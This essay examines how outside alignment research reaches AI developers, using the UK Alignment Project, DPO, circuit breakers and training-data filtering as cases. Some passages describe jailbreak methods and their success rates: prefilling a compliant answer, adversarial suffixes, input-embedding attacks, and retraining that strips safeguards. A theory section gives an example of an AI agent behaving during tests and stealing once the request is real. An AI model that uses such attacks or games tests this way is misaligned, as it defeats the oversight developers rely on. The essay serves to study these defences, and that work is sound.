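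Several people who ran the fund also left the institute in 2026. Irving and two colleagues joined researchers from Timaeus, an alignment nonprofit, to found Resolution, which works on alignment theory and on automating alignment research with AI. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

DARPA's programs often lost their managers before the handover, and the same could happen at the Alignment Project. Each grantee works with a research sponsor at the institute, typically through monthly calls. A sponsor who leaves takes knowledge of the project and perhaps useful contacts at AI companies. But Resolution wants to collaborate with those companies, so its founders may help ideas from the fund reach them.

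### Models and computing power

Grantees can receive cloud computing and API credits. An API lets researchers send requests to a company's model and read its answers, but it doesn't normally let them examine the model's internal workings or decide how the company trains it.

If the 60 projects shared the £5 million from AWS equally, each would have about £83,000. At an assumed £2 an hour per AI chip, that would pay for eight chips running continuously for seven months. A team could use them to retrain existing open models, but not to train a frontier model from scratch.

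The institute's own staff have priority access to leading models, but the fund does not offer grantees this access, unreleased models, or a place in a developer's training run. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the developer Thinking Machines, describes a similarly limited offer of up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models whose weights are public.

Resolution expects outside groups to have a harder time getting access to AI developers' best models. Developers now keep some of these models private for long periods, and they may refuse to share them with groups that lack strong security. Unlike a small university team, a large nonprofit can spread the cost of that security over many projects.

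OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that companies should do the work that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing, while independent researchers explore theories and unusual ideas. This division makes good use of each side's strengths, but it also means that outsiders will mostly produce early research, which someone at a company will have to take through the expensive tests that follow.

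### Theory: what should an AI remember?

Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead one of the theoretical projects. They study mechanism design, which means choosing rules that lead people to act as the rule-maker intends, even when they have different goals and know things the rule-maker doesn't. Auctions are a common example. In alignment, the rules are for an AI system that may have abilities its developer has not discovered.

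Part of the project concerns memory, because a developer can make an AI forget in ways that an employer can't make a person forget. Suppose an AI agent receives ten requests to handle a company's payments, of which the first nine are tests and the tenth is real. The agent gains 5 points if it steals the real money and loses 1 point if it is caught stealing in a test.

An agent that knows this schedule and remembers the earlier requests can behave nine times and steal on the tenth. If it forgets each request, it can't tell which one it is facing. Stealing then has a 1 in 10 chance of gaining 5 points and a 9 in 10 chance of losing 1. That is an average loss of 0.4 points, so the agent does better by behaving.

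This invented example relies on two assumptions that a proof cannot establish. The agent has to respond to rewards and penalties as the theory predicts, and it must not recognize tests from their content. Another grant from the fund addresses the second assumption. The ELLIS Institute (2026) announced two years of funding for five researchers to study whether models can detect that they are being tested.

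Bergemann and Morris's group could test forgetful agents through an API, since the software around a model often controls what it remembers between tasks. But a model might also learn during training what tests usually look like. To find out whether forgetting still works in that case, a developer would have to train a large model under the proposed rules and compare it with an ordinary one. Even if the trial succeeded, customers might object, because an agent that forgets earlier work is less useful.

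### Experiment: teaching values with documents

The fund has also supported *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), an experimental study that is already out. Developers first train a language model on enormous amounts of text, then on examples of how it should respond. Alignment midtraining adds a stage in between, which trains the model on many documents about the values or rules it should follow. This is meant to help the model behave well in situations the later examples don't cover.

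AI companies already study this technique. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellows program, found that two models could learn different values from the same later training if they were first trained on different documents. The method also substantially reduced harmful behavior by AI agents.

Baines and colleagues tested how easily later training could undo the effect. They invented a world in which a model chooses one of five ships for a trading run. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another described dispatchers who maximize profit. They trained the largest model, which had about 110 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 190 million tokens (pieces of words) from one set or the other.

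Next, the researchers trained each model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit pointed to the same ship. They then tested the models on cases where the two conflicted. In the main variation, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored the opposite motive.

| Documents the model read | Followed them after neutral examples | Followed them after 2% opposing examples |
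|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximize profit | 92% | 46% |

In ordinary conversation, the model that now mostly chose profit still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so a developer who only asked a model about its values could miss the problem.

The documents also did little for rules that the later examples left out. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. The documents raised the largest model's compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent, and a smaller model's from 26 to 37 percent.

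There are good reasons to doubt that a frontier model would be this fragile. The charter was fictional, whereas honesty comes up in many places in the text a frontier model is trained on before midtraining. The researchers' later training was also much shorter than what companies use, and it didn't include learning from human feedback. They acknowledge that their methods may not match those of frontier developers and ask the companies to be more open about theirs.

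A developer could still use the finding without adopting a new method. It would first need to repeat the experiment with its own documents, model and training process. Then it could look for examples in its training data that contradict its written rules, and add direct demonstrations of the most important rules.

| Stage | Memory rules | Midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a result | The economists prove when forgetting helps | Baines and colleagues published theirs in September 2026 |
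| Test it outside a company | Researchers check whether real models fit the theory | The same team tested models of up to 110 billion parameters |
| Test it on a frontier model | A developer trains a model under the new rules | A developer repeats the experiment with its own training data |
| Put it into use | The developer limits what its agents remember | The developer corrects its data and adds demonstrations |

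The midtraining result is much closer to the third stage, and a developer could start with a small internal model at modest cost. The memory rules would also change a product that customers use.

### What company money buys

OpenAI says its contribution did not influence how the fund chose projects, and the timing supports this because OpenAI joined after the UK AI Security Institute had reviewed the proposals. Its money allowed more of them to receive grants. The earlier backers had more opportunity to influence the choice. The institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria, but does not say whether Anthropic or Amazon did so.

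The UK AI Security Institute also encouraged applicants to consider what companies need. One of its five criteria was whether a proposal was "actionable", which included how well it fit the needs of industry or regulators. The institute's *Our priority research areas* refers applicants who want more ideas to lists of problems from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Starting from a developer's list should make a result more useful to that developer, but could leave fewer people working on problems the developer has overlooked.

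The choice of projects shows little sign of this so far. They cover economics, cognitive science and mathematics, and OpenAI says it wants the fund to support ideas that don't fit any company's plans. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict. The fund also supports LawZero, a nonprofit designing an AI system to judge evidence without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, sits on the fund's advisory board, and the institute says it considers conflicts of interest when it reviews applications.

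The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers set up with philanthropists, chose projects closer to the companies' immediate work than the Alignment Project did. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all contributed to the fund, and their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, now manages it. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million, most of which test, monitor or measure AI systems. The comparison is only suggestive, because the fund had asked for proposals on topics such as biosecurity and the evaluation of AI agents.

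The companies' contributions are weak evidence of demand. In its announcement, OpenAI committed money to research but no staff or computing power to trying out the results. In its launch statement, Anthropic welcomed the chance to work with the institute but did not promise to adopt the results either. Arm invested much more in CHERI and still did not adopt the design.

Legal rights should be a smaller obstacle. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), researchers own what they invent, but the fund receives a free worldwide license that it can pass on to others. Under the same terms, papers, code and prototypes count as finished work, so a grantee can complete a project successfully without any developer having tried the result.

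### How long adoption could take

The institute recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, so many will still be running in 2027 and some could finish in early 2028. No developer is known to have adopted a result ten months after the first awards, but that is too early to call the fund a failure.

Developers could act quickly on a finding about existing training methods. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up an outside study by Tice and colleagues the same year it appeared, though there is no evidence that the Alignment Project paid for that work. If a developer repeated the experiments by Baines and colleagues in a few months and found the same weakness, it could change how it trains a model released in 2027. Outsiders might never know, since a company can clean up its training data without announcing why.

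A more reasonable guess for the memory rules is 2029 or 2030. The economists may need most of their grant period to develop the theory, and other researchers would then need a year or so to turn it into software and test it. A developer's own trials could take another year. AI may shorten the first stage because it has become very good at mathematics, but a developer would still have to agree to the trials.

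Resolution's founders wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how developers train frontier models. They were arguing for a new organization, but they had also just run the Alignment Project. They think superintelligence could arrive within a few years. If it does, a method that takes until 2030 may come too late for the first systems that need it.

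## Three methods from outside the leading AI companies, and which were taken up

Outside research can reach a large AI developer much faster than the Alignment Project's theoretical work is likely to. In May 2023 researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler way to train a model on people's judgments of its answers. By July 2024 Meta was using it for its Llama 3 models. There is less evidence that outside research led developers to adopt two later methods, both aimed at dangerous uses of AI. No public evidence shows that any frontier developer uses circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal states when it starts to produce harmful text. Companies do use the other method, filtering dangerous material out of training data, but OpenAI was doing so before the main outside study appeared.

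All three methods are unusually well documented, which makes them good case studies. But a method that no developer tried would be much less well documented, so these three are a poor sample and cannot show how often developers adopt outside work.

### How DPO works

Before DPO, the usual way to train a model on human preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer asks people which of two answers they prefer and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The language model then writes many more answers, and training pushes it toward those the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps it close to the original model, because the reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) called this process complex and often unstable. The developer has to train several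 models and keep generating text throughout.

The Stanford team found a way to skip the reward model. They began with a standard formula in which a rater's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards. Researchers already knew that a perfectly trained RLHF model's probability of writing an answer is the starting model's probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and divided by a total over every possible answer to that prompt. Nobody can compute that total in practice, but it is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This leaves a formula for the rater's choice that contains only the probabilities of the two answers, and a developer can train a model directly on that formula.

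For one pair of answers, let *A* be how many times likelier the model is to write the preferred answer than it was before training, and let *B* be the same ratio for the rejected answer. Training tries to reduce this number, called the loss:

−ln σ(β ln *A* − β ln *B*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

The setting β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose β is 0.1 and a rater prefers a summary that includes a post's main point to one that omits it.

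| Change since training began | β ln *A* − β ln *B* | Predicted chance that the rater prefers the better summary | Loss | Relative weight of this pair in the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Better summary 10 times likelier, worse one 10 times less likely | 0.46 | 61% | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Better summary 1,000 times likelier, worse one 1,000 times less likely | 1.38 | 80% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
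| Better summary 10 times less likely, worse one 10 times likelier | −0.46 | 39% | 0.95 | 0.61 |

A thousandfold increase in the probability of a 50-word summary takes an average increase of only about 15 percent in the probability of each word. The last column shows that training gives the most weight to pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. The researchers found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

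The DPO paper tested the method on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the main experiment, models summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. It preferred the DPO model's summary about 61 percent of the time, and that of a model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, 57 percent of the time. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58 percent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36 percent of comparisons with human summaries and PPO won 26 percent.

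These leads are modest, and the team had put little effort into tuning DPO. But a simpler method is worth adopting even if it only matches the old one.

The US Office of Naval Research and a Stanford seed grant for research on AI in education supported the work. A Stanford research center provided some of the computing. One experiment used 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had published, so the team did not have to collect its own.

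### From Stanford to Llama 3

Rafailov and colleagues had left open whether DPO would work on much larger models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's engineers tried both methods and found that DPO needed less computing at large scale and performed better, especially at following instructions. They set β to 0.1, as in the example above, and trained in several rounds, mostly on new comparisons of answers from the best models of earlier rounds. Meta therefore still had to pay to collect people's preferences.

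Meta also adjusted the training to correct a weakness. The loss depends only on *A* divided by *B*, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. For example, a model that makes the better summary half as likely and the worse one 1/200 as likely gets the same loss as in the second row of the table.

This is strong evidence of adoption, because Meta named the outside method, compared it with the alternative, and published the settings it used in a released model. The process took about fourteen months, while most of DARPA's technologies took at least five years to reach the field.

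Other researchers soon produced variants. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) describes two of them: SimPO, which does not need to compare the model with its starting version, and Step-DPO, which evaluates each step of a long chain of reasoning separately. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the original method much simpler to implement than RLHF and more stable in training.

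By 2026 some developers had moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for tasks with a definite right answer. A program checks whether a math answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and gives a score of 1 or 0. *DéjàQ* (2026) explains GRPO, a popular algorithm for this, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training compares the attempts. If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so training makes the two correct attempts more likely and the other six less likely.

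Like DPO, this approach avoids the reward model. The developers of Mellum 2, a language model, chose it partly because errors in a reward model could have misdirected training, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). Other developers use both methods. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), a report on a model for European languages, describes training with a variant of DPO, followed by reinforcement learning on 143,000 problems with checkable answers. Preference training is still useful because no program can check whether a letter of condolence is kind. But a developer able to adopt a new training method within a year can also drop it quickly.

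### Circuit breakers

Preference training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers often get around the refusal. One simple trick is to write the first few words of an answer that complies and let the model continue. In tests reported in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), this worked 85 percent of the time on Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model. The team, from the security startup Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wanted to make a model unable to continue a harmful answer, however the attacker had started it.

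As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a representation. The researchers trained a modified version of the model on two sets of text:

- On harmful text, they trained its representations to point in a direction unrelated to the original model's. They measured this with the cosine, which is 1 for two lists that point the same way and 0 for two that are unrelated. With only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0.
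- On ordinary conversations and proper refusals, they trained its representations to stay as close as possible to the original's.

Training began with all the weight on the harmful text and gradually shifted weight to the ordinary text until both counted equally. When the model refused a harmful request, it did not produce the representations the researchers wanted to disrupt, so they deleted the harmful requests from the training examples and kept only the harmful answers.

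The training took 20 minutes on a single AI chip. The table shows how often two small models complied with harmful requests before and after it, and how often they refused ordinary ones.

| Test | Llama-3-8B before | After | Mistral-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with no attack | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
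| Attacker adds a computer-generated string of text to the request | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Attacker changes the numbers that represent the input | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| Refusals of ordinary requests | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

The models' scores on general ability tests fell by less than 1 percent. The extra refusals are a more serious drawback, because customers would notice a model refusing four more of every hundred harmless requests. Still, Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time, refused 20.6 percent of the same requests.

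The team also tried leaving the model unchanged and adding a small classifier that stops the answer if the model's representations look harmful. On five of the tests, this reduced Llama's average compliance from 32.6 to 6.8 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for circuit breakers. The attackers in these tests did not know about the classifier, so it might do worse in real use. But a developer could add, update or remove it without retraining the model.

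Critics soon found weaknesses in circuit breakers. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to an attack that alters the numbers a model receives as input, and the attack succeeded every time. It requires direct access to the model, which customers of a private model don't have, and Zou and colleagues had already described it as unrealistically strong. A later test showed that retraining a protected model on harmless encyclopedia text quickly made the circuit breakers ineffective. This is a more practical problem for open models, because a company that adapted one to its own documents might remove the protection by accident.

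Zou and colleagues name no funder for the work.

### Six months on xAI's list

The clearest sign of interest from a frontier developer came from xAI, which makes the Grok models. Its draft risk management plan from February 2025 listed circuit breakers, citing Zou and colleagues, among the safeguards that xAI "may potentially utilize" in future models (xAI, 2025).

By August, xAI had dropped circuit breakers from its plan. The finished version listed three safeguards against misuse: training models to refuse, standing instructions to the model, and filters that check what users ask and what the model answers (xAI, 2025). The company kept the same three types the following June (xAI, 2026). It did not explain the change, and it may never have tried circuit breakers on Grok.

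The August plan suggests why a company might manage without circuit breakers. xAI's target was for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A company can pursue that target with filters around the model, which are easier to change when attackers find a new trick. Circuit breakers might still add protection, but they would have to improve on the combination of safeguards already in place.

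### Filtering dangerous knowledge from training data

Circuit breakers try to suppress what a model has already learned. The alternative is to keep the dangerous material out of its training data. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, head of the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, had long been interested in this idea, but nobody had explored it publicly. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested it together.

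In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about dual-use biology, which is knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons. A word search first looked for terms such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92 percent of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then check the rest and return the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had caught. According to EleutherAI's blog summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, the main filtering run did not need a large language model.

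The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 AI chips, which would cost less than £6,000 at the £2 per chip-hour assumed earlier for the Alignment Project. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model. That share should be even smaller for a frontier model, because training a larger model takes more computing, while the classifier can stay the same size.

The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about the dangerous topics and did no better than chance on one form of the test. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

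The researchers also tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it after 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. This resistance matters most for open models, because anyone can download and retrain them, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

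The protection has limits:

- **A determined attacker could train for longer.** The attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, which is cheap. The researchers think that good training material would be harder to obtain, since the makers of the dataset they used had spent more than $200,000 on it and an accompanying test.
- **A filtered model can use information that someone gives it.** It performed well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breakers helped with this, but no combination of defenses withstood both retraining and a supplied passage.
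- **Filtering seems to work for facts but not for attitudes.** Other researchers had removed rude and hateful text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate as a result.

The third limit affects how much we can conclude about alignment from the study. A model that knows nothing about viruses is less useful to a terrorist, but it is no more honest and no more likely to follow its developer's intentions.

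Seven of the study's ten authors were affiliated with the AI Security Institute. The cloud company CoreWeave donated chips to EleutherAI for developing the filters, and a Cambridge fellowship partly supported O'Brien.

### Adoption or independent invention?

In August 2025, the month O'Brien and colleagues published their study, OpenAI released two open models called gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss* system card reports that the company had filtered the training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI paper, adds that the company roughly halved the material it used from several biology datasets.

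OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024, more than a year before the outside study appeared. The publication dates alone might therefore mislead a reader into thinking that OpenAI had quickly adopted the method.

Anthropic published its own experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, on August 19, 2025, within days of the outside study. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch. Scores on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, which they reported as a 33 percent reduction in performance relative to random guessing. If guessing scores 25 percent, as on a test with four choices, the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8.

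Anthropic's researchers almost certainly began this experiment before they could read the finished outside paper, because they could hardly have designed it, trained the models and tested them in a few days. The two teams may still have discussed the idea earlier. In his forum posts, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien called the results similar and was glad that both teams had reached them.

In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, researchers from Anthropic and Stanford later tested filtering individual tokens, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This removed the unwanted ability more effectively than filtering whole documents, while preserving related abilities. But the largest models had only 1.8 billion parameters, and the experiment doesn't show that Anthropic uses the method in its products.

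The outside study is still useful, even though OpenAI developed its filters independently. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code, so a small developer can copy the method. They also measured how well the filtering withstood deliberate retraining. But a public funder could not claim credit for OpenAI's filters, just as ARPA-E could not claim credit for all the private money its startups raised.

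### Why low cost was not enough

DPO spread quickly partly because it is simple and takes little computing power, and Meta gave its lower computing needs as one of its advantages. But circuit breakers needed only 20 minutes on one chip, at least for a small model, and there is no sign of similar uptake.

| | DPO | Circuit breakers | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | Less than the method it replaced | 20 minutes on one chip for a small model | Less than 1% of training |
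| Where it fits | Replaces an existing stage | Adds a stage after the main training | Requires training a new model from the beginning |
| What a customer might notice | Better answers | More refusals of harmless requests | Weaker knowledge of some areas of biology |
| Best evidence of use | Meta's account of Llama 3 | A possible safeguard in xAI's draft | Companies' own filters, at least one of them older than the study |

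An important difference is that DPO replaced something Meta already needed. Any company that sells a chatbot has to train it to give answers people like, and DPO worked with the same kind of data as RLHF. Meta could run both methods and keep the better one. Customers could also see that the resulting model followed instructions better. DPO is therefore a weak precedent for methods that mainly benefit people who never use the product.

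Circuit breakers were harder to justify. They add a training stage and mainly prevent rare misuse, but their main drawback affects ordinary users. Early critics also gave companies a technical reason to hesitate, so weak demand may not be the whole explanation.

Filtering shows that companies will sometimes pay for protection that mainly benefits outsiders. By 2025 several of them had warned publicly that their models might soon help people make biological weapons, and had committed to safeguards. Such commitments can create demand for a method inside a company even when customers don't ask for it. Filtering is cheap to run but expensive to test properly, because a developer has to train at least one model from scratch to see the effect. That favors a company's own researchers, who can build the test into a training run the company has already planned.

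### What developers disclose

A system card or model report is good evidence of adoption when the developer names the method, describes how it was used and identifies the model. Meta did all three for DPO. xAI named circuit breakers in its draft plan, but only as a possibility. OpenAI confirmed that it had filtered the data for gpt-oss, but gave too little detail for an outsider to tell how closely its method resembled EleutherAI's.

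O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful material, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked that it worked. Companies have some reason to withhold a detailed list of what they removed, since it could help an attacker find that material. That reason does not apply to the percentage of documents removed or the cost of the filter.

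A lack of public evidence that a company uses a method is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't. A developer could have trained a model with circuit breakers, or tested them and found that they didn't work, without publishing either fact. The second possibility matters as much as the first to a researcher deciding whether to improve the method or abandon it.

DPO's lead may also look larger than it is because some developers disclose more about their training than others. Llama 3 and Bielik have detailed public training reports, so their use of preference methods is easy to document. A company that keeps its models private can adopt an outside method without disclosing it.

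## Whether alignment research faces the same gap, and what could close it

Meta quickly adopted DPO, but no frontier developer is known to use circuit breakers, so the evidence on whether publicly funded alignment research gets used is mixed. Some people expect a wide gap between research and use, some expect a narrow one, and others think adoption is the wrong thing to measure. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the gap is narrow for methods that improve a product and wide for methods that mainly protect other people, and that it varies by company. Bridging funds, written agreements and better access would mostly help methods that a developer already has some reason to want. Legal duties and purchasing rules could create that reason, but the rules now in force call for disclosure and let developers choose their own methods.

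### The case for a wide gap

A developer that adds a costly safeguard takes on an expense that its rivals can avoid. In the policy memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) accepts that companies will fix failures that hurt their business, such as a chatbot that gives customers bad service. They are less likely to pay for basic research on how models behave, because it earns little in the short term. They may also neglect accidents that arise when many AI agents interact, since nobody knows who would be liable.

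Some safeguards also remove abilities that customers pay for. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from 30 countries, gives the example of coding, which is very valuable for legitimate work but also useful for cyberattacks. A developer can filter virology out of the training data and lose few customers, but filtering out everything that helps a hacker would probably make the model worse at the coding that customers want.

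Secrecy makes it hard for an outside team to design a method that fits a developer's training process, and the team may not find out that the developer has already tried the idea and dropped it. Outside teams also work mostly with small models, and a method that works on a model with 7 billion parameters may fail on a much larger one. If cost, poor fit and failure at scale each eliminated half of the remaining methods, one in eight would reach a product.

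### The case for a narrow gap

*Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, by AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, gives a commercial reason for optimism. RLHF began as an alignment technique, and the leading developers now use it because a chatbot trained without it could not compete. AE Studio lists ten more studies in which a method often described as a safety measure also improved performance. In one, a model solved more math problems when researchers gave it feedback on every step of a solution.

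Software also doesn't need a factory, so a developer that likes a method can try it in its next training run. Developers employ researchers who read outside work, and OpenAI followed up on an outside study of alignment midtraining the same year it appeared. Bengio and colleagues report that companies with private models frequently adopt techniques first developed on open models.

RLHF is a weaker example than it looks, because much of the early work came from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind and so never had to pass from a public funder to a company. Half of AE Studio's ten examples measure accuracy on tasks such as mathematics, planning and answering from documents, and a model can improve at those without becoming any less likely to deceive its users. Another is a way to limit the abilities a model loses during RLHF, so at least some alignment training does make models less capable. AE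 Studio itself says that not every technique will bring enough benefit to offset its drawbacks.

### The case that adoption is the wrong measure

A public funder might reasonably choose not to aim for adoption. On this view, a grant succeeds if it shows that a popular training method is fragile, gives a government laboratory a better test, or trains someone a developer later hires. OpenAI's proposed division of labor with outside researchers fits this view. Kraprayoon proposes spending about $40 million a year on a fellowship for young researchers and the managers of small, fast grants.

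GAO's *DOD Rapid Innovation Program* (2015) reports that Pentagon officials considered some projects useful even though they had no buyer. The Army did not buy a prototype field kitchen that one company delivered, but it planned to use the results to write the requirements for a later purchase program.

Tests also have a ready adopter in government. In May 2026, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI had already renegotiated similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A university team with a better test for deception could therefore offer it to CAISI without first persuading a developer to change a model.

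This is the right way to judge much early research, but it makes failure hard to recognize, because almost any grant produces papers and graduates. A funder that takes this view should name in advance who ought to act differently because of the research, then check whether they did. It also has to accept that some dangers will remain until developers change how they train models, however good the tests are.

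### How many people work on safety

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the share of staff working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta ranges from under 1 percent at the lowest company to under 5 percent at the highest. These figures are rough upper limits from reviewers who used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. They also exclude AI systems, which now do some of the research.

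Even a small share of a company's staff can be enough people to read and test outside work. For example, 3 percent of a company of 5,000 is 150 people. What they work on matters more than how many there are. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, in the post-training teams of most AI companies, work in some sense on improving a model's behavior by adjusting its outputs, and that 10 to 50 people across the whole field work on removing dangerous knowledge or behavior from models. The larger group does work that customers notice, as AE Studio would predict.

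The companies also organize the work differently. Arb Research lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, including separate ones for interpretability, control and stress-testing. It lists two at xAI, nominally focused on misuse, and reports that Meta describes safety as "integrated into" its other research. A university group with a new interpretability method would know which team to contact at Anthropic but might not find an interpretability team at xAI.

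Personal contacts at AI companies are not enough to get a method adopted either. Zico Kolter and Dan Hendrycks co-wrote the circuit breakers paper, and Arb Research lists Kolter at OpenAI and Hendrycks as an adviser to xAI. Hendrycks's role may help explain why xAI's draft plan mentioned the method, but the finished plan left it out, and OpenAI is not known to use it.

### How well safeguards work, and who uses them

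By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, which describe the tests and protections they intend to use as their models become more capable. The number had more than doubled within a year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had strengthened the safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. These safeguards mainly protect people outside the companies, so they are evidence against the most pessimistic position.

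But a framework is a statement of intent, and companies' actual protections vary. When Arb Research averaged three outside groups' safety scores for the five companies, the best company got 51 percent and the two worst each got 17. Arb also reports that Chinese companies often publish a model's weights as soon as training ends, without even basic safeguards. Researchers therefore have to persuade each developer separately to adopt a new alignment method, and success with the most careful one is little evidence that the others will adopt it.

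Known methods also remain unreliable. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads. In tests, attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Bengio and colleagues warn that safeguards developed in training may not carry over to the more varied situations in which people use AI agents. Baines and colleagues found this kind of weakness in midtraining.

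Poor generalization is partly a technical problem, so the valley of death does not explain every case in which a developer declines a method. Some of DARPA's 1991 programs also failed because the technology was not ready. But poor generalization also creates demand for better methods, because a company that sells agents wants them to behave well in situations its engineers did not foresee. It would have a commercial reason to adopt an outside method that achieved this.

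The evidence supports the optimists on methods that make a product more reliable, and the pessimists on methods that reduce a rare danger but leave customers somewhat worse off. The Alignment Project will provide a better test. If the gap is generally narrow, developers should credit several of its 60 projects in system cards by the end of 2028. If they credit none, the pessimists will have the better case, although developers could be keeping some successes secret.

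### Money for the missing stage

The Pentagon has had many bridging funds, which pay for the work between a prototype and its first use. GAO's *Defense Technology Development* (2013) examined 20 programs that had committed about $7.9 billion over three years, and found that on average they reported passing more than 70 percent of their projects to users. The rate was lower for the Rapid Innovation Program, where 22 of the 44 projects from its 2011 funding that had finished by July 2014 made the transition.

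Most of the other programs chose technologies that were already fairly mature, and many checked beforehand that a user wanted the result, so the difference does not show that they were better at helping projects. The Rapid Innovation Program accepted projects at readiness levels 2 to 8, and about half began below level 6. In this invented example, without any help, a mature project has an 80 percent chance of adoption and an immature one has a 30 percent chance.

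| Fund | Projects chosen | Effect of the money | Transition rate | Adoptions it caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90 mature, 10 immature | None | 75% | 0 |
| Mixed | 50 mature, 50 immature | None | 55% | 0 |
| Ambitious | 100 immature | Raises the chance from 30% to 50% | 50% | 20 |

Because of selection effects, a fund's record can be a poor measure of what it adds. The ambitious fund is the only one worth paying for, even though it has the worst record, because the cautious fund achieves nothing despite having the best. Measuring what a fund adds requires comparing its projects with similar ones that it turned down.

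The 70 percent figure is also generous because it includes projects that went to organizations such as test centers for further development. About a quarter of the projects did. If that means a quarter of the successes, excluding them would lower the rate to a little over 50 percent. Most of the programs did not track what happened after the handover. The Pentagon did not act on GAO's advice to require tracking, because following hundreds of projects would take too much work.

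The Rapid Innovation Program's failures are more informative than its rate:

| Who ran the projects | Finished | Passed to a user | Worked, but no user committed | Needed more work | Not good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Navy | 17 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
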